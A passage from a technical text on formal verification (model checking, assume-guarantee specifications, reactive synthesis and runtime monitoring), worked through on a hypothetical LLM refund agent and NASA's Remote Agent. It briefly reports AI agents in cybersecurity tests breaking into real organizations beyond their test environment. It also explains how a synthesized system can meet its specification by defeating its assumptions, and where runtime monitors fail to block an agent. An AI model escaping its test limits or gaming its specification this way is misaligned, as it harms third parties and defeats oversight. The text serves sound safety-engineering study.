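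Edmund Clarke, one of the inventors of model checking, gave an invited talk about his "27-year Quest to Overcome the State Explosion Problem" (NASA conference proceedings, 2009). Each of the remedies exploits some regularity that many real systems have, and none removes the problem in general.

SPIN uses *partial-order reduction* to check fewer of the orders in which processes can take turns. If ten processes each have one step to take and no step affects another, the steps can happen in more than 3.6 million orders. Together these orders pass through 1,024 different states, and they all end in the same one. If the property doesn't depend on the order either, the checker can follow just one order, which passes through only 11 states.

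*Binary decision diagrams* represent a set of states as a graph instead of a list. The graph tests true-or-false variables one at a time in a fixed order and stores identical parts only once. The checker can then compute the successors of a whole set in one operation. For twenty customers under A, the reachable states are those in which every customer satisfies (prepare ∨ refund) → ok. There are about 10¹² such states, but the diagram needs only a few nodes per customer, and the layered search still finishes after three rounds.

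This works only with a good variable order. If the diagram tests each customer's phase and approval together, later nodes don't need to record anything about earlier customers. If it tests all twenty phases first, it needs a separate node for every possible set of customers who need a valid approval, which takes more than a million nodes. For some functions, such as the middle digits of a binary product, the diagram is exponentially large whatever the order.

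*Bounded model checking* gives up on covering every run at once. It asks whether the system can go wrong within k steps, and writes the question as a single formula of ordinary logic. For k = 2 this is

Init(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ Step(s₁, s₂) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ Bad(s₁) ∨ Bad(s₂))

A program called a SAT solver then searches for values of the true-or-false variables that make the formula true. For the refund agent without A, it finds no solution for k = 0 or k = 1, but for k = 2 it finds three states that form a violation. With A, it finds no solution for k = 2 either. In this case that is a complete proof, because the agent can get to every reachable state within two steps. For a real system, the number of steps needed is usually unknown or far too large to check.

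Induction over several steps can sometimes turn a bounded check into a proof. Under A, refund → ok isn't inductive over one step, but it is over two. If two successive states satisfy it, so does the next, because a violation could only come from (prepare, ok false), and under A no state leads there. The first two states of every run also satisfy refund → ok, so the property holds throughout every run and doesn't need to be strengthened.

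IC3, an algorithm that Aaron Bradley introduced in 2011, automates the search for an inductive invariant without writing out long runs. It keeps a series of increasingly broad conditions, each true of every state that the system can reach within a certain number of steps. When a state that satisfies one of these conditions could lead to a violation, IC3 uses the solver to check whether the system can get to that state. If it can't, IC3 adds a constraint that excludes that state and as many similar states as possible. It stops when two successive conditions are equivalent, because that condition is then an inductive invariant.

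For the refund agent under A, IC3 would find that (prepare, ok false) leads to a bad payment and that no state leads to (prepare, ok false). It would then add prepare → ok, the same strengthening we found by hand. Without A, it would trace (prepare, ok false) back to the initial state (check, ok true) and report a counterexample. A successful run of IC3 also produces an inductive invariant. A separate, much simpler program can check this invariant against the three conditions of the invariance rule, so other people can use the result without having to trust IC3.

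The remaining remedy is to leave out most of the variables at first. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* automates this process, which engineers otherwise carry out by hand. The checker starts with a very coarse model, and when it finds a violation, it tries to reproduce it in the fully detailed model. If it can't, the counterexample is spurious, and the checker uses the step where the reproduction failed to decide which detail to add.

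Suppose the coarse model of the refund agent records only whether the agent is paying and whether ok is true. It then merges (check, ok false) and (prepare, ok false) into one state. The agent can start in this merged state and pay from it, so the checker reports a payment without approval after one step. This is a false alarm, because (check, ok false) doesn't lead to refund in the detailed model. The checker removes it by distinguishing check from prepare. If the full model also recorded names, amounts and dates, the checker could finish this proof without using them. For systems with infinitely many states, though, the checker may keep adding details forever.

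### Unfinished searches and the choice of method

A model checker that runs out of time or memory without finding a violation has proved nothing about the states it didn't reach. The share of states it covered isn't the probability that the system is correct, because a depth-first search may have spent the whole time exploring variations on one early choice. Any bug may also be in the states that are hardest to reach.

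A bounded result is more definite, but it holds only within its bound. The DynamoDB bug that engineers at AWS found with TLA+ took 35 steps to appear, so a complete search of the first 30 steps would have missed it. If a system runs indefinitely, any bound on steps covers only a tiny part of its life. A bound on the number of components is also limited, because a result for three customers doesn't automatically apply to four. Neither kind of bound can establish that a reply always comes eventually.

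Trying to prove safety with an invariant can also be inconclusive. A step that breaks φ may start in an unreachable state, as it did for refund → ok. The prover then has to work out whether to fix the system or change φ.

Model checking is usually better early on, when the design has few states and probably contains mistakes. Engineers don't need to understand why the design should work, and a failed check produces a run they can read. Proof by invariant is better when amounts are unlimited or the number of customers can vary. It also shows which facts the design depends on. If a programmer later changes one step of the refund agent, they only need to check that the new step preserves φ, provided the initial states and the requirement stay the same.

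The methods also work well together. Manna and colleagues built STeP to combine them, so that a model checker could verify individual components of a system too large to check all at once. A user stuck on a proof can have the model checker look for a counterexample in the meantime. For the refund agent, it seems sensible to check a model with two or three customers first, then use the invariance rule to extend the result to any number of them.

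### The Remote Agent

NASA had an unusual chance to compare a model checker's findings directly with what later went wrong. In May 1999 an AI system called the Remote Agent took control of the space probe Deep Space 1. The Remote Agent consisted of a planner, a component that diagnosed faults, and the Executive, which carried out plans by running many tasks at once. Two years earlier, Havelund and colleagues had used SPIN to check part of the Executive.

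They looked at how tasks reserve the conditions they need. A task that needs a camera to be on, for example, locks this condition in a table so that no other task can turn the camera off. If the camera fails anyway, a background process called the daemon has to notice and stop the tasks that depend on it. The team checked two requirements. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and

G(property broken → F tasks informed)

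where "informed" means that the affected tasks have ended. The formula has the same form as G(request → F reply).

The team reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP to a 500-line model with a few tasks and conditions. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and the verification took one week. Versions of the model had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and SPIN checked each in at most 20 seconds. SPIN exposed five errors: one that left locks in place, three that broke the formula above, and a harmless one that made some code run twice. The Remote Agent's programmers said they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

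The team had simplified the code informally, without proving that the model preserved the code's errors. All five errors were real, but the model could have missed others.

One of them involved the daemon, which sleeps when it has nothing to do. Before going to sleep, it compares event counters to see whether anything has changed since its last check. SPIN found a run in which the daemon sees no change, but a condition breaks just before it goes to sleep. The signal arrives too early to wake the daemon, which then goes to sleep and misses the failure. The refund agent has the same weakness when it pays based on an approval that may have changed since the check. The team suggested preventing any interruption between comparing the counters and going to sleep, much as a payment tool can read the approval and pay in one transaction.

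On 17 May 1999, the Remote Agent took control of the probe. The next morning, when the agent had achieved 70 percent of its objectives, the ground team noticed that it hadn't carried out a command. The Executive was stuck. One of its tasks had checked for new events and found none, but an event had arrived after the check, just before the task went to sleep. The process that produced these events was waiting for a signal from the sleeping task, so neither could continue. It was the same mistake that SPIN had found in the daemon, in a different part of the Executive. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not triggered the deadlock, because it depended on very unlikely timing.

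The mission's engineers found the cause the same day from data the probe sent back. They ran a shorter scenario that Friday and achieved the remaining objectives. They also wrote a patch, but the mission team decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the problem was very unlikely to recur.

Havelund's group then tried to find the error over a weekend without knowing where it was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others turned the central part into a small Java program, which their tool Java PathFinder translated for SPIN, and SPIN reported the deadlock. This is weaker evidence for model checking than the discovery in 1997, because members of both teams had recognized the pattern from the earlier error, and SPIN only confirmed that the suspected deadlock could happen.

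To keep the Java model finite, the group made its event counter restart at zero after two, again without proving that this was safe. They later used a tool that replaced the counters with true-or-false facts, such as "the task's count equals the event's count". When a new event arrives, this fact changes from true to false. If it was already false, the tool keeps it false where it can prove that this is correct, and otherwise allows both values. The simplified program therefore covers everything the original can do, however high the counters go. The user still had to choose which facts to track.

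Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why their first check did not cover the code that failed. First, they wanted to evaluate the technology rather than validate the Remote Agent, and they lacked the resources to check the whole agent. Second, the programmers wrote the faulty code after the check had ended.

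## Assumptions about the environment, and what follows when they fail

The proof that the refund agent never pays without approval covers only the runs in which A is true, meaning that the company's lock keeps a valid approval valid until the payment. Most results about reactive systems depend on an assumption about the environment, because no component can work correctly in every possible environment. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives the example of a circuit that expects a 0 or a 1 on each input wire. If a wire carries a voltage halfway between the two, the output can be meaningless. In another example, a queue reads a signal from the receiver and, if the receiver is ready, sends it the next message. If the receiver changes the signal after the queue reads it but before the queue sends the message, even a correct queue can violate the communication protocol. A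 specification that required the queue to behave properly in that case would be difficult or impossible to implement.

Making A true has its own drawbacks. While the lock is on, an employee who discovers a fraud can't stop the payment, even if the agent spends another minute drafting a letter. Someone also has to build the lock and make sure every program that can change an approval respects it. If the lock fails, the proof no longer guarantees anything about what the agent will do.

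### What a plain implication permits

Let S be the requirement G(refund → ok). If we write the conditional requirement in the obvious way, as A → S, a single failure of the lock makes it true of that run, whatever the agent did before or after the failure. This is because A is true or false of a whole run, so a failure at any time makes A false.

Suppose an agent never checks for approval. It makes an unapproved payment in its third state and keeps making them for a year, while the lock works perfectly. Then the lock fails once. That failure makes A false, so the run satisfies A → S, even though every earlier unapproved payment happened while the lock was still working. An auditor using this formula would have to accept the year's log.

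The agent itself still fails the requirement, because it also has runs in which the lock never fails. Abadi and Lamport argue that this holds generally, because a system could exploit the loophole only by predicting that its environment will later break the assumption, and it can't predict what it doesn't control. But a system that can't predict a violation may still be able to cause one, as an example below shows. Abadi and Lamport had used plain implication in an earlier paper, *Composing Specifications*, and replaced it mainly because a stronger formula gives simpler rules for combining components.

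What happens after the failure is a more deliberate choice. *A Logical View of Composition* describes a system's obligations as void when its environment operates incorrectly. ContrAgent, a tool for supervising AI agents presented in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), likewise marks a contract as idle once its assumption has permanently failed.

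### One step longer

Abadi and Lamport's stronger reading requires the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption. Say that a formula holds for the first n states of a run if some continuation of those n states satisfies it. A run then meets the specification with assumption E and guarantee M when

- E → M is true of the run, and
- for every n ≥ 0, if E holds for the first n states, M holds for the first n + 1 states.

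E is defined to hold for the empty sequence, so M must always hold for the initial state. Jonsson and Tsay show that adding operators that refer to the past lets LTL express such specifications concisely.

The two readings give different results for the refund agent:

| Run | A → S | S holds one step longer than A |
|---|---|---|
| (check, ok false), (prepare, ok false), (refund, ok false), and the lock fails a year later | true | false |
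| (check, ok true), (prepare, ok false), (refund, ok false), … | true | true |
| (check, ok true), (prepare, ok true), (refund, ok false), … | true | false |

In the second run, the lock fails on the step to the second state. S has to hold for the first two states, which it does, and the bad payment in the third state is allowed. In the third run, the lock fails on the step to the third state, so S has to hold for the first three states. It doesn't, because the agent pays without approval in the third.

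The original refund agent can produce this last run, so it satisfies A → S but not the stronger specification. In the run, an employee withdraws the approval in the same step as the agent starts to pay, which breaks the assumption and the guarantee together. Abadi and Lamport avoid this by writing a component's guarantee so that only a change to the component's own outputs can break it. S doesn't have this form, because it includes ok, which the employees control.

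### Verifying components separately

The extra step matters most when two components rely on each other. Abadi and Lamport use two programs that share the variables c and d, both initially 0. One program repeatedly sets c to the value of d, and the other repeatedly sets d to the value of c. The first guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is always 0, and the second guarantees that d is always 0, assuming that c is always 0. In this case, both guarantees hold without any assumption when the programs run together.

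The same reasoning leads to a false conclusion if each program promises that its variable "eventually equals 1" instead of "is always 0". Each program still keeps its promise if the other does, because it copies the other's value, but together they leave both variables at 0 forever.

For the safety version, the stronger reading turns the circular argument into an ordinary induction. Suppose both promises hold for the first n states. Each program's assumption then holds for those n states, so each promise holds for the first n + 1. Since this step applies from n = 0 onward, both promises hold forever. If each promise only had to hold as long as its assumption, we couldn't infer from the first n states that either promise holds in the next one. The induction doesn't work for "eventually equals 1", because no finite beginning of a run can break that promise.

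Their Composition Theorem extends this to any number of components. Suppose component j guarantees Mⱼ one step longer than its assumption Eⱼ, and the whole system is supposed to guarantee M one step longer than E. Let C(P) be the strongest safety property that follows from P, as in the splitting of a requirement into safety and liveness. It is enough to prove three things:

1. C(E) and all the C(Mⱼ) together imply every component's assumption Eᵢ.
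2. E and all the Mⱼ together imply M.
3. All the C(Mⱼ) imply C(M) even if C(E) fails at some point, provided that the relevant variables stop changing from then on.

The third condition supplies the extra step for the whole system. All three conditions concern a complete system with nothing outside it, so the methods of the previous section apply to them.

The assumption about the other components can be much simpler than a full description of them. In the divisor program from the previous section, one process reduces a number a and the other reduces a number b. Abadi and Lamport refine the first process so that it copies b into a private variable and then subtracts the copy from a. This would go wrong if b changed between the two actions. Verifying the refined process only requires assuming that b doesn't change while a is larger than b, which the original design of the other process already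 guarantees. There is therefore no need to examine all the ways in which the two refined processes can interleave.

In a larger example, they prove that two queues in series, each with room for N messages, behave as one queue with room for 2N + 1, because the channel between them holds one more message. The proof also assumes that different components never change their outputs on the same step. Engineers can easily overlook such side conditions when they combine components that different teams have specified. The conditions also take work to prove, and Lamport titled a later paper *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*. For a system as small as the refund agent, checking the whole model at once is easier.

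### Could any system meet the requirement?

Besides checking whether a given system meets a requirement, one can ask whether any system could. The requirement G(refund → X ok), "pay only if the approval will still be valid one step later", is satisfiable, since many runs satisfy it. But employees can withdraw the approval right after any payment, so an agent can guarantee the requirement only by never paying. If the agent must also pay regularly, no implementation can guarantee both requirements. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, says that meeting a similar requirement takes clairvoyance.

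A requirement is *realizable* if some system satisfies it whatever the environment does. *Reactive synthesis* constructs such a system automatically. Alonzo Church posed the problem for circuits in the 1960s. In the early 1980s, researchers tried to extract programs from temporal formulas by looking for runs that satisfy them. Pnueli points out that such programs are acceptable only if the environment cooperates fully. *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) instead treats the environment as an opponent.

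The system and its environment play a game with infinitely many rounds. In each round, the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. The system wins if the resulting run satisfies the formula. The formula is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins against every sequence of inputs.

For a safety requirement, a program can solve the game by elimination. It starts with the states that don't themselves break the rule, and repeatedly removes every state from which the environment can force the next state out of the remaining set. For the original refund agent without A, this removes everything:

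| Round | States that drop out | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (refund, ok false) | The agent is paying without approval. |
| 1 | (prepare, ok true), (prepare, ok false) | An employee can make the next state (refund, ok false). |
| 2 | (check, ok true) | The next state is always a prepare state. |
| 3 | (check, ok false), (refund, ok true) | An employee can make the next state (check, ok true). |

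The original agent follows a fixed rule, so it has no choices in this game. Suppose a designer may choose the rule freely, as long as the agent goes through check and prepare before it pays. The agent could then stay safe by remaining in check, but it would never pay anyone. If it chooses its next phase before it knows the new value of ok, any rule that lets it pay is unsafe, because an employee may withdraw the approval on the same step that the agent moves to refund. G(refund → ok) together with GF refund is therefore unrealizable, even if we assume GF ok.

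If the agent can instead see the new value of ok before it commits to the payment, the requirement becomes realizable under GF ok, because the agent can wait in prepare until the approval is valid and pay at that moment. The test shows that the design has to give the agent access to the current approval at the moment of payment, since more careful checking at the start of the round can't solve the problem.

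Sometimes a specification is unrealizable because it lacks an assumption about the environment. Pnueli describes an arbiter that gives one resource to several clients in turn. No arbiter can guarantee that it will serve every client unless the clients are required to release the resource, since one client could keep it forever.

Synthesis from full LTL takes an extreme amount of computation. Piterman (2022), in the lecture slides *Reactive Synthesis*, credits Pnueli and Rosner with showing that it is complete for doubly exponential time. If a formula of length n took exactly 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, one of length 5 would take about 4 billion steps and one of length 6 about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Pnueli recalls that this result discouraged research on synthesis for a long time.

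The most influential way round the problem was to restrict the formulas. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, use a class called GR(1), whose basic form is

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ)

If every assumption p is true infinitely often, every guarantee q must be too. Each p and q is a condition on single states, and further conditions restrict the initial states and the steps that each side may take. With m assumptions, n guarantees and N states, the number of operations on sets of states grows at most in proportion to m × n × N². The method has been used on two small industrial designs, a buffer from IBM and the arbiter for a widely used type of computer bus. Engineers can also use it only to check whether a specification is realizable, and then write the system by hand.

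### Winning by defeating the assumption

A synthesis program looks for any strategy that makes the formula true. An implication is true whenever its assumption is false, so the program may choose a strategy that makes the environment violate the assumption. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises to win a match if none of his players gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by training the team well, or by injuring a player himself shortly before the end.

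One of their formal examples carries over to the refund agent. Let approve be true when an employee approves a new claim, and suppose the company assumes

B = GF approve ∧ G(approve → X(¬approve W refund))

Let B be the assumption that employees keep approving claims but never approve a new one until the agent has paid the last. The company asks for a system that satisfies B → GF refund. An agent that never pays satisfies this specification. After the first approval, the employees can either stop approving claims, which breaks the first half of B, or approve another, which breaks the second half. B is false on every run of this agent, so the implication is always true.

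This is the gap in the argument about prediction. The agent doesn't need to foresee that the employees will break B, because its own behaviour prevents them from keeping it.

In GR(1) synthesis, a system can satisfy its specification by making the environment's assumptions fail. The strategies in the 2011 paper by Bloem and colleagues either keep satisfying each guarantee in turn or, from some point on, prevent one of the assumptions from ever being true again. The paper therefore recommends a stricter reading of the implication from assumptions to guarantees, in which the system must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions.

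One of its examples has an input x and an output y. The environment must keep x true and make x and y equal infinitely often. The system must keep y equal to x from the second state on and make y false infinitely often, but it can't do both while x stays true. With a plain implication, the system can still win by always setting y to the opposite of x. This breaks its own safety guarantee, but it also keeps x and y from ever being equal, so the environment can't meet its requirements either. On the stricter reading, the specification is unrealizable, which alerts the engineer to the conflict.

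The stricter reading doesn't help with B → GF refund. The guarantee, GF refund, is a liveness property, so there is no particular moment at which an agent that never pays a refund breaks it. Abadi and Lamport's extra step makes no difference for the same reason.

Another remedy is to check the assumption itself. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires that the environment be able to satisfy an assumption whatever the system does. A and GF ok pass this test, because employees can leave every approval valid. B fails it. The company can repair B by replacing GF approve with "whenever no approved claim is waiting for payment, an employee eventually approves one". If the agent then refuses to pay, the employees can wait without violating the assumption, and the agent fails the requirement as it should. Bloem and colleagues (2014) call a similar condition rather strong, because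 it rules out assumptions that describe a cooperative environment quite accurately. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes automatic checks for unnecessary assumptions and for positions from which the system can falsify a safety assumption.

Even a system that never causes its assumptions to fail may behave badly when something else breaks them. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues imagine a flight control system that must work as long as at most 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, a system built to satisfy the plain implication may stop serving planes altogether. A better system would respond a little more slowly or turn away only the last plane.

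There are several ways to design a system for an environment that may violate its assumptions. Some synthesis methods preserve the system's full guarantees through up to k violations, provided that it then has a long enough period without violations to recover. Others allow small violations of the guarantees in proportion to violations of the assumptions, for instance by counting the steps on which each is violated, though this count has no meaning for a liveness property. A semi-autonomous controller can instead warn a human operator at least a set number of steps before it might fail.

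Many of these methods plan only for the worst case, so a system that can't guarantee success against the most hostile environment may make no attempt to succeed against others. One proposal is to reject any strategy that another strategy *dominates*, meaning that the other succeeds whenever the first does and in at least one further case. Under GF refund alone, paying approved claims dominates never paying, even though the employees could defeat both strategies by approving nothing. Another proposal is to synthesize two components together so that each works with any partner that meets the partner's specification. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues conclude that every approach they reviewed falls short on at least one of their four goals: being correct when the assumptions hold, doing as well as possible when they don't, continuing to pursue success when it looks out of reach, and helping the environment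 satisfy the assumptions.

### Repairing the refund agent

For the refund agent, the solution of the game suggests a repair that makes the lock unnecessary for safety. In prepare, the agent calls the payment tool described earlier, which reads ok and pays in one transaction. If ok is false, the tool does not pay and the agent returns to check.

| Current state | Next state if ok is now true | Next state if ok is now false |
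|---|---|---|
| check, ok true | prepare, ok true | prepare, ok false |
| check, ok false | check, ok true | check, ok false |
| prepare, ok true or false | refund, ok true | check, ok false |
| refund, ok true | check, ok true | check, ok false |

No step leads to (refund, ok false), and the agent starts in check. The condition refund → ok is therefore an inductive invariant without the strengthening that the earlier proof needed. The proof makes no assumptions about customers or employees.

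Regular payment is a different matter. GF refund needs approvals to arrive, so it needs something like GF ok. But GF ok isn't enough by itself, because the run can repeat the states

(check, ok true), (prepare, ok false), (check, ok false)

forever. The approval is valid infinitely often, but someone always withdraws it before the payment. With A as well, an approval that the agent sees in check stays valid until the tool pays, and the agent pays infinitely often.

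The table compares the two designs under each set of assumptions.

| Assumptions | Original agent: G(refund → ok) | Original agent: GF refund | Repaired agent: G(refund → ok) | Repaired agent: GF refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | yes | no |
| GF ok | no | yes | yes | no |
| A | yes | no | yes | no |
| A and GF ok | yes | yes | yes | yes |

When both assumptions hold, the two designs give the same guarantees. They differ when approvals keep arriving but the lock fails. The original agent keeps paying and may pay without approval, while the repaired agent never pays without approval but may stop paying altogether. So when the lock fails, the repaired design preserves safety but not progress. Most companies would prefer this, since a late refund is easier to put right than money sent to a fraudster. But a customer who is owed money may wait forever, and anyone who can withdraw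 approvals at the right moments can block every refund.

The repaired agent also violates G(ok → F refund) on the repeating run, whereas the original agent satisfied this property without any assumptions.

Assumption A is stronger than the repaired agent needs. The agent pays exactly when it finds a valid approval in check and the approval is valid again two steps later, so it is enough for this to happen infinitely often. If the company let the agent wait in prepare instead of returning to check, GF ok alone would guarantee regular payment. But the agent might then send a refund it had prepared weeks earlier, when the amount owed was different, so returning to check seems worth the stronger assumption.

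Safety now depends on the payment tool. The tool must read the current approval, not a stored copy. The database must prevent the approval from changing between that read and the payment, and the agent must have no other way to move money. These are also assumptions, but whereas A concerned the behaviour of everyone who could withdraw an approval, these concern one small program and its database, which engineers can inspect, test or verify.

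### Evidence that assumptions fail

Verified software has failed at this kind of boundary. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs by reviewing and testing the code. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients, and some invalidated the guarantees the proofs were supposed to provide.

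Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, but none in the verified protocols themselves. Most were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system, and the others were in the specifications and the verification tools. In Chapar, for instance, a network packet that arrived twice could break the consistency of the stored data. The proofs held for the parts they covered, and the bugs came from false assumptions about everything else. These assumptions concerned only a small fraction of the code that was trusted without proof, so targeted tests could check them. A toolkit the researchers built to do this detected 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

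The study covers only three research systems, and its bug count can't show how many bugs remained in them or how many there would have been in similar unverified systems. For the refund agent, it does suggest checking the code that reads the approval record, the database's transaction settings, and the messages between the tool and the bank.

Tests of AI agents also depend on assumptions about the agents' environment. In July 2026, OpenAI found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had probably broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during tests. In both cases, the assumption that the agents could not reach real systems from the test environment was false.

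Some assumptions are easier to monitor than others. The assumption A is a safety property, so a program that reads a log of phases and approvals can report a violation the first time the lock fails. GF ok is a liveness property, so no finite log can show that it has been violated.

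## Monitoring and blocking while the system runs

A company that buys a refund agent may never see its code, and nobody can write down everything its language model might do, but the company can still check each run as it happens. In *runtime verification*, a program called a monitor reads the trace of a running system and compares it with a formula, without needing a model of the system. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, point out that this is usually far easier than model checking, because the monitor checks one sequence rather than every sequence the system could produce. This avoids state explosion, but the verdict covers only what has happened so far in that run.

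### From a formula to a verdict

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite run, but a monitor only ever has a finite trace. Bauer and colleagues therefore consider all the ways in which the trace could continue:

- The formula is violated if no continuation satisfies it.
- It is satisfied if every continuation satisfies it.
- Otherwise it is undecided.

They argue that two verdicts would be misleading, and give an example from C++. A C++ program creates some objects before its main routine starts, in no fixed order. A thread that starts during this phase may try to use a lock that doesn't exist yet. The requirement is ¬spawn U init, meaning that no thread starts until initialization is complete. Before either event has happened, "true" would suggest that the danger has passed, and "false" would be a false alarm.

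The monitor comes from the formula automatically:

1. Take the formula and its negation, and turn each into a Büchi automaton.
2. In each automaton, delete every state from which no accepting run can start. The automaton can then read a finite trace exactly when some continuation of the trace satisfies its formula.
3. Run both automata on the trace, keeping track of all the states that each could be in.
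4. If the formula's automaton has no possible state left, report "violated". If the negation's automaton has none left, report "satisfied". If both still have one, report "undecided".
5. Merge any states of the combined machine that always lead to the same verdicts.

For G(refund → ok), the formula's automaton has one state, which can read anything except a payment without a valid approval. The negation's automaton is the one from model checking, with states "searching" and "found". It can read anything while searching, so it never runs out of states and the monitor never reports "satisfied". An agent that has made no bad payments so far might still make one later. The finished monitor has only two states, undecided and violated.

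The monitor for the lock assumption A = G(((check ∨ prepare) ∧ ok) → X ok) must store one more fact. It has two undecided states, "free" and "bound", and a violated state. When it reads check or prepare with a valid approval, it moves to bound, which means ok must also be true in the next state it reads. If the approval is no longer valid in that next state, A is violated. If the agent has reached refund with the approval still valid, the monitor returns to free.

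Here are both monitors on a trace of the original agent in which the lock fails:

| Observed state | Monitor for G(refund → ok) | Monitor for A |
|---|---|---|
| (check, ok false) | undecided | undecided (free) |
| (check, ok true) | undecided | undecided (bound) |
| (prepare, ok false) | undecided | violated |
| (refund, ok false) | violated | violated |

The monitor for A gives one step's warning, which is enough time to stop the payment. If the employee had withdrawn the approval one step later, as the agent started to pay, both monitors would have reported the violation at the same step.

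This construction reports a violation as soon as the formula alone makes it certain. Some tools give up this guarantee to run faster. ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues, keeps the part of the formula that the agent still has to satisfy and simplifies it after each event. It reports a violation when this remainder simplifies to "false", which can happen after the violation is already certain. For example, if a formula both requires and forbids a payment on the next step, a program that doesn't detect the contradiction will report the violation a step late.

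In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length. Bauer and colleagues tried 97 LTL formulas from a public collection based on real specifications. For 54 of them, the monitor had roughly as many states as the formula had symbols, and always fewer than the two automata used to build it. A monitor like this stores only its current state, however long the run. Formulas about individual customers and amounts need more memory, because the monitor has to store which approvals are valid. MonPoly, the monitor used in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026), handles formulas that include both data and time limits.

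### Formulas that stay undecided

The monitors for the other 43 formulas (44 in a later passage of the paper) had a single state, "undecided". G(request → F reply) has such a monitor. The formula is a liveness property, so no finite trace can violate it. A finite trace can't show that it holds either, since a later request may go unanswered forever.

Bauer and colleagues use Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks's definition of monitorability. A formula is *non-monitorable after a trace* if no further finite observation could lead to a verdict of violated or satisfied. It is *monitorable* if there is no such trace. Once a trace has made a formula non-monitorable, the company can switch the monitor off without missing a verdict.

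A deadline makes the reply requirement monitorable. The monitor for G(request → F≤10 reply), with the limit counted in steps, has twelve states: one for no open request, ten for the number of steps left to answer the oldest open request, and one for a violation. It never reports "satisfied", but it can reach a violation from any undecided state if a request goes unanswered past its deadline.

Monitorability is a weaker promise than it sounds, because it requires only that a verdict remain possible. Take the requirement that the agent never pays without approval and pays at least once:

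G(refund → ok) ∧ F refund

The property "the agent eventually makes a payment, and every payment is approved" is monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition, because an unapproved payment could violate it at any time. But an agent that never pays also violates it, and on that run the monitor stays undecided forever. An infinite run with no reported violation may therefore still violate this property, whereas it would satisfy a safety property. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties* contrasts Pnueli and Zaks's definition with stricter ones that admit only some safety properties.

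When a trace leaves a formula undecided, Xiao and colleagues also report whether the formula would be true if the session ended now. An unanswered request is then reported as a pending obligation, which becomes a failure if the session ends without a reply. This depends on sessions ending, so someone has to choose a deadline for an agent that runs indefinitely.

Knowledge of the system can also let a monitor reach a verdict earlier. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) observe that some knowledge of a monitored system is almost always available, for instance from its designers' models, and they use it as an assumption in the monitor. For the refund agent, a monitor that assumed the six-state model and A could report after the first state that G(refund → ok) is satisfied, because every continuation that fits the assumptions satisfies it. This verdict would have no basis if the lock then failed,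 so the monitor also has to keep checking that the trace fits the assumptions.

### What blocking can enforce

A monitor placed between the agent and its tools can prevent violations as well as report them. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which requirements a monitor can enforce if all it can do is observe a program's steps and halt the program before the next one. His argument has three parts:

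- The monitor judges each run by itself, so it can't enforce a hyperproperty such as "the secret does not influence the output".
- The monitor can't rely on future actions, because the program might stop at any time. If the trace is unacceptable as it stands, the monitor has to reject it, even if the next action would have put things right.
- Any run that the monitor rejects, it rejects after finitely many steps.

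Only safety properties meet all three conditions, so this kind of monitor can't enforce anything else. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file, which a two-state automaton can enforce. The rule also works around the first limit by being stricter than necessary. It keeps the file's contents from leaking but also blocks harmless messages, and the strictest possible policy would block every run.

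Schneider also noted that some safety properties are unenforceable. Basin, Jugé and colleagues explain many of these cases in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012) by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" because it can refuse the login. It can't enforce "every request leads to a delivery within three time units", which is also a safety property, because the violation happens when the clock ticks past the deadline, and halting the program doesn't stop the clock. A requirement is enforceable only if every violation comes from an action the monitor can prevent.

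By this test, a monitor for the refund agent can detect a late reply or a failure of the lock but can't prevent either, because it controls neither time nor the employees. It can enforce G(refund → ok) if every payment passes through it and the approval can't change between the monitor's check and the payment. Without the lock, as in the original agent, the approval can change during that interval.

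Jay Ligatti and others later showed that a monitor can enforce some requirements outside the safety class if it can also suppress a program's actions and insert new ones. Suppose each payment needs an entry in the company's ledger, and the agent pays first and writes the entry afterwards. A trace that ends just after the payment is unacceptable, so a monitor that can only halt the agent would have to forbid the payment. A monitor that can suppress actions holds the payment back until the agent submits the entry, then carries out both. This works only if the agent can continue without the result of the payment. If the entry has to include the bank's transaction number, the agent will wait for it indefinitely, and the monitor would have to pay and write the entry itself.

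Suppression also has to come before the action. ContrAgent can withhold a tool's result from the language model if the result violates an assumption, but as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't undo what the tool has already done. When ContrAgent blocks a call, it sends the model a message that identifies the rule involved and may include an alternative, so that the agent can continue with a permitted action.

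### Blocking before it is too late

Even a monitor that blocks every bad action may intervene too late, because the agent may have no good actions left. Suppose the refund agent has to follow two rules:

- It pays only while the approval is valid.
- If it promises a customer a refund, it pays on one of the next two steps.

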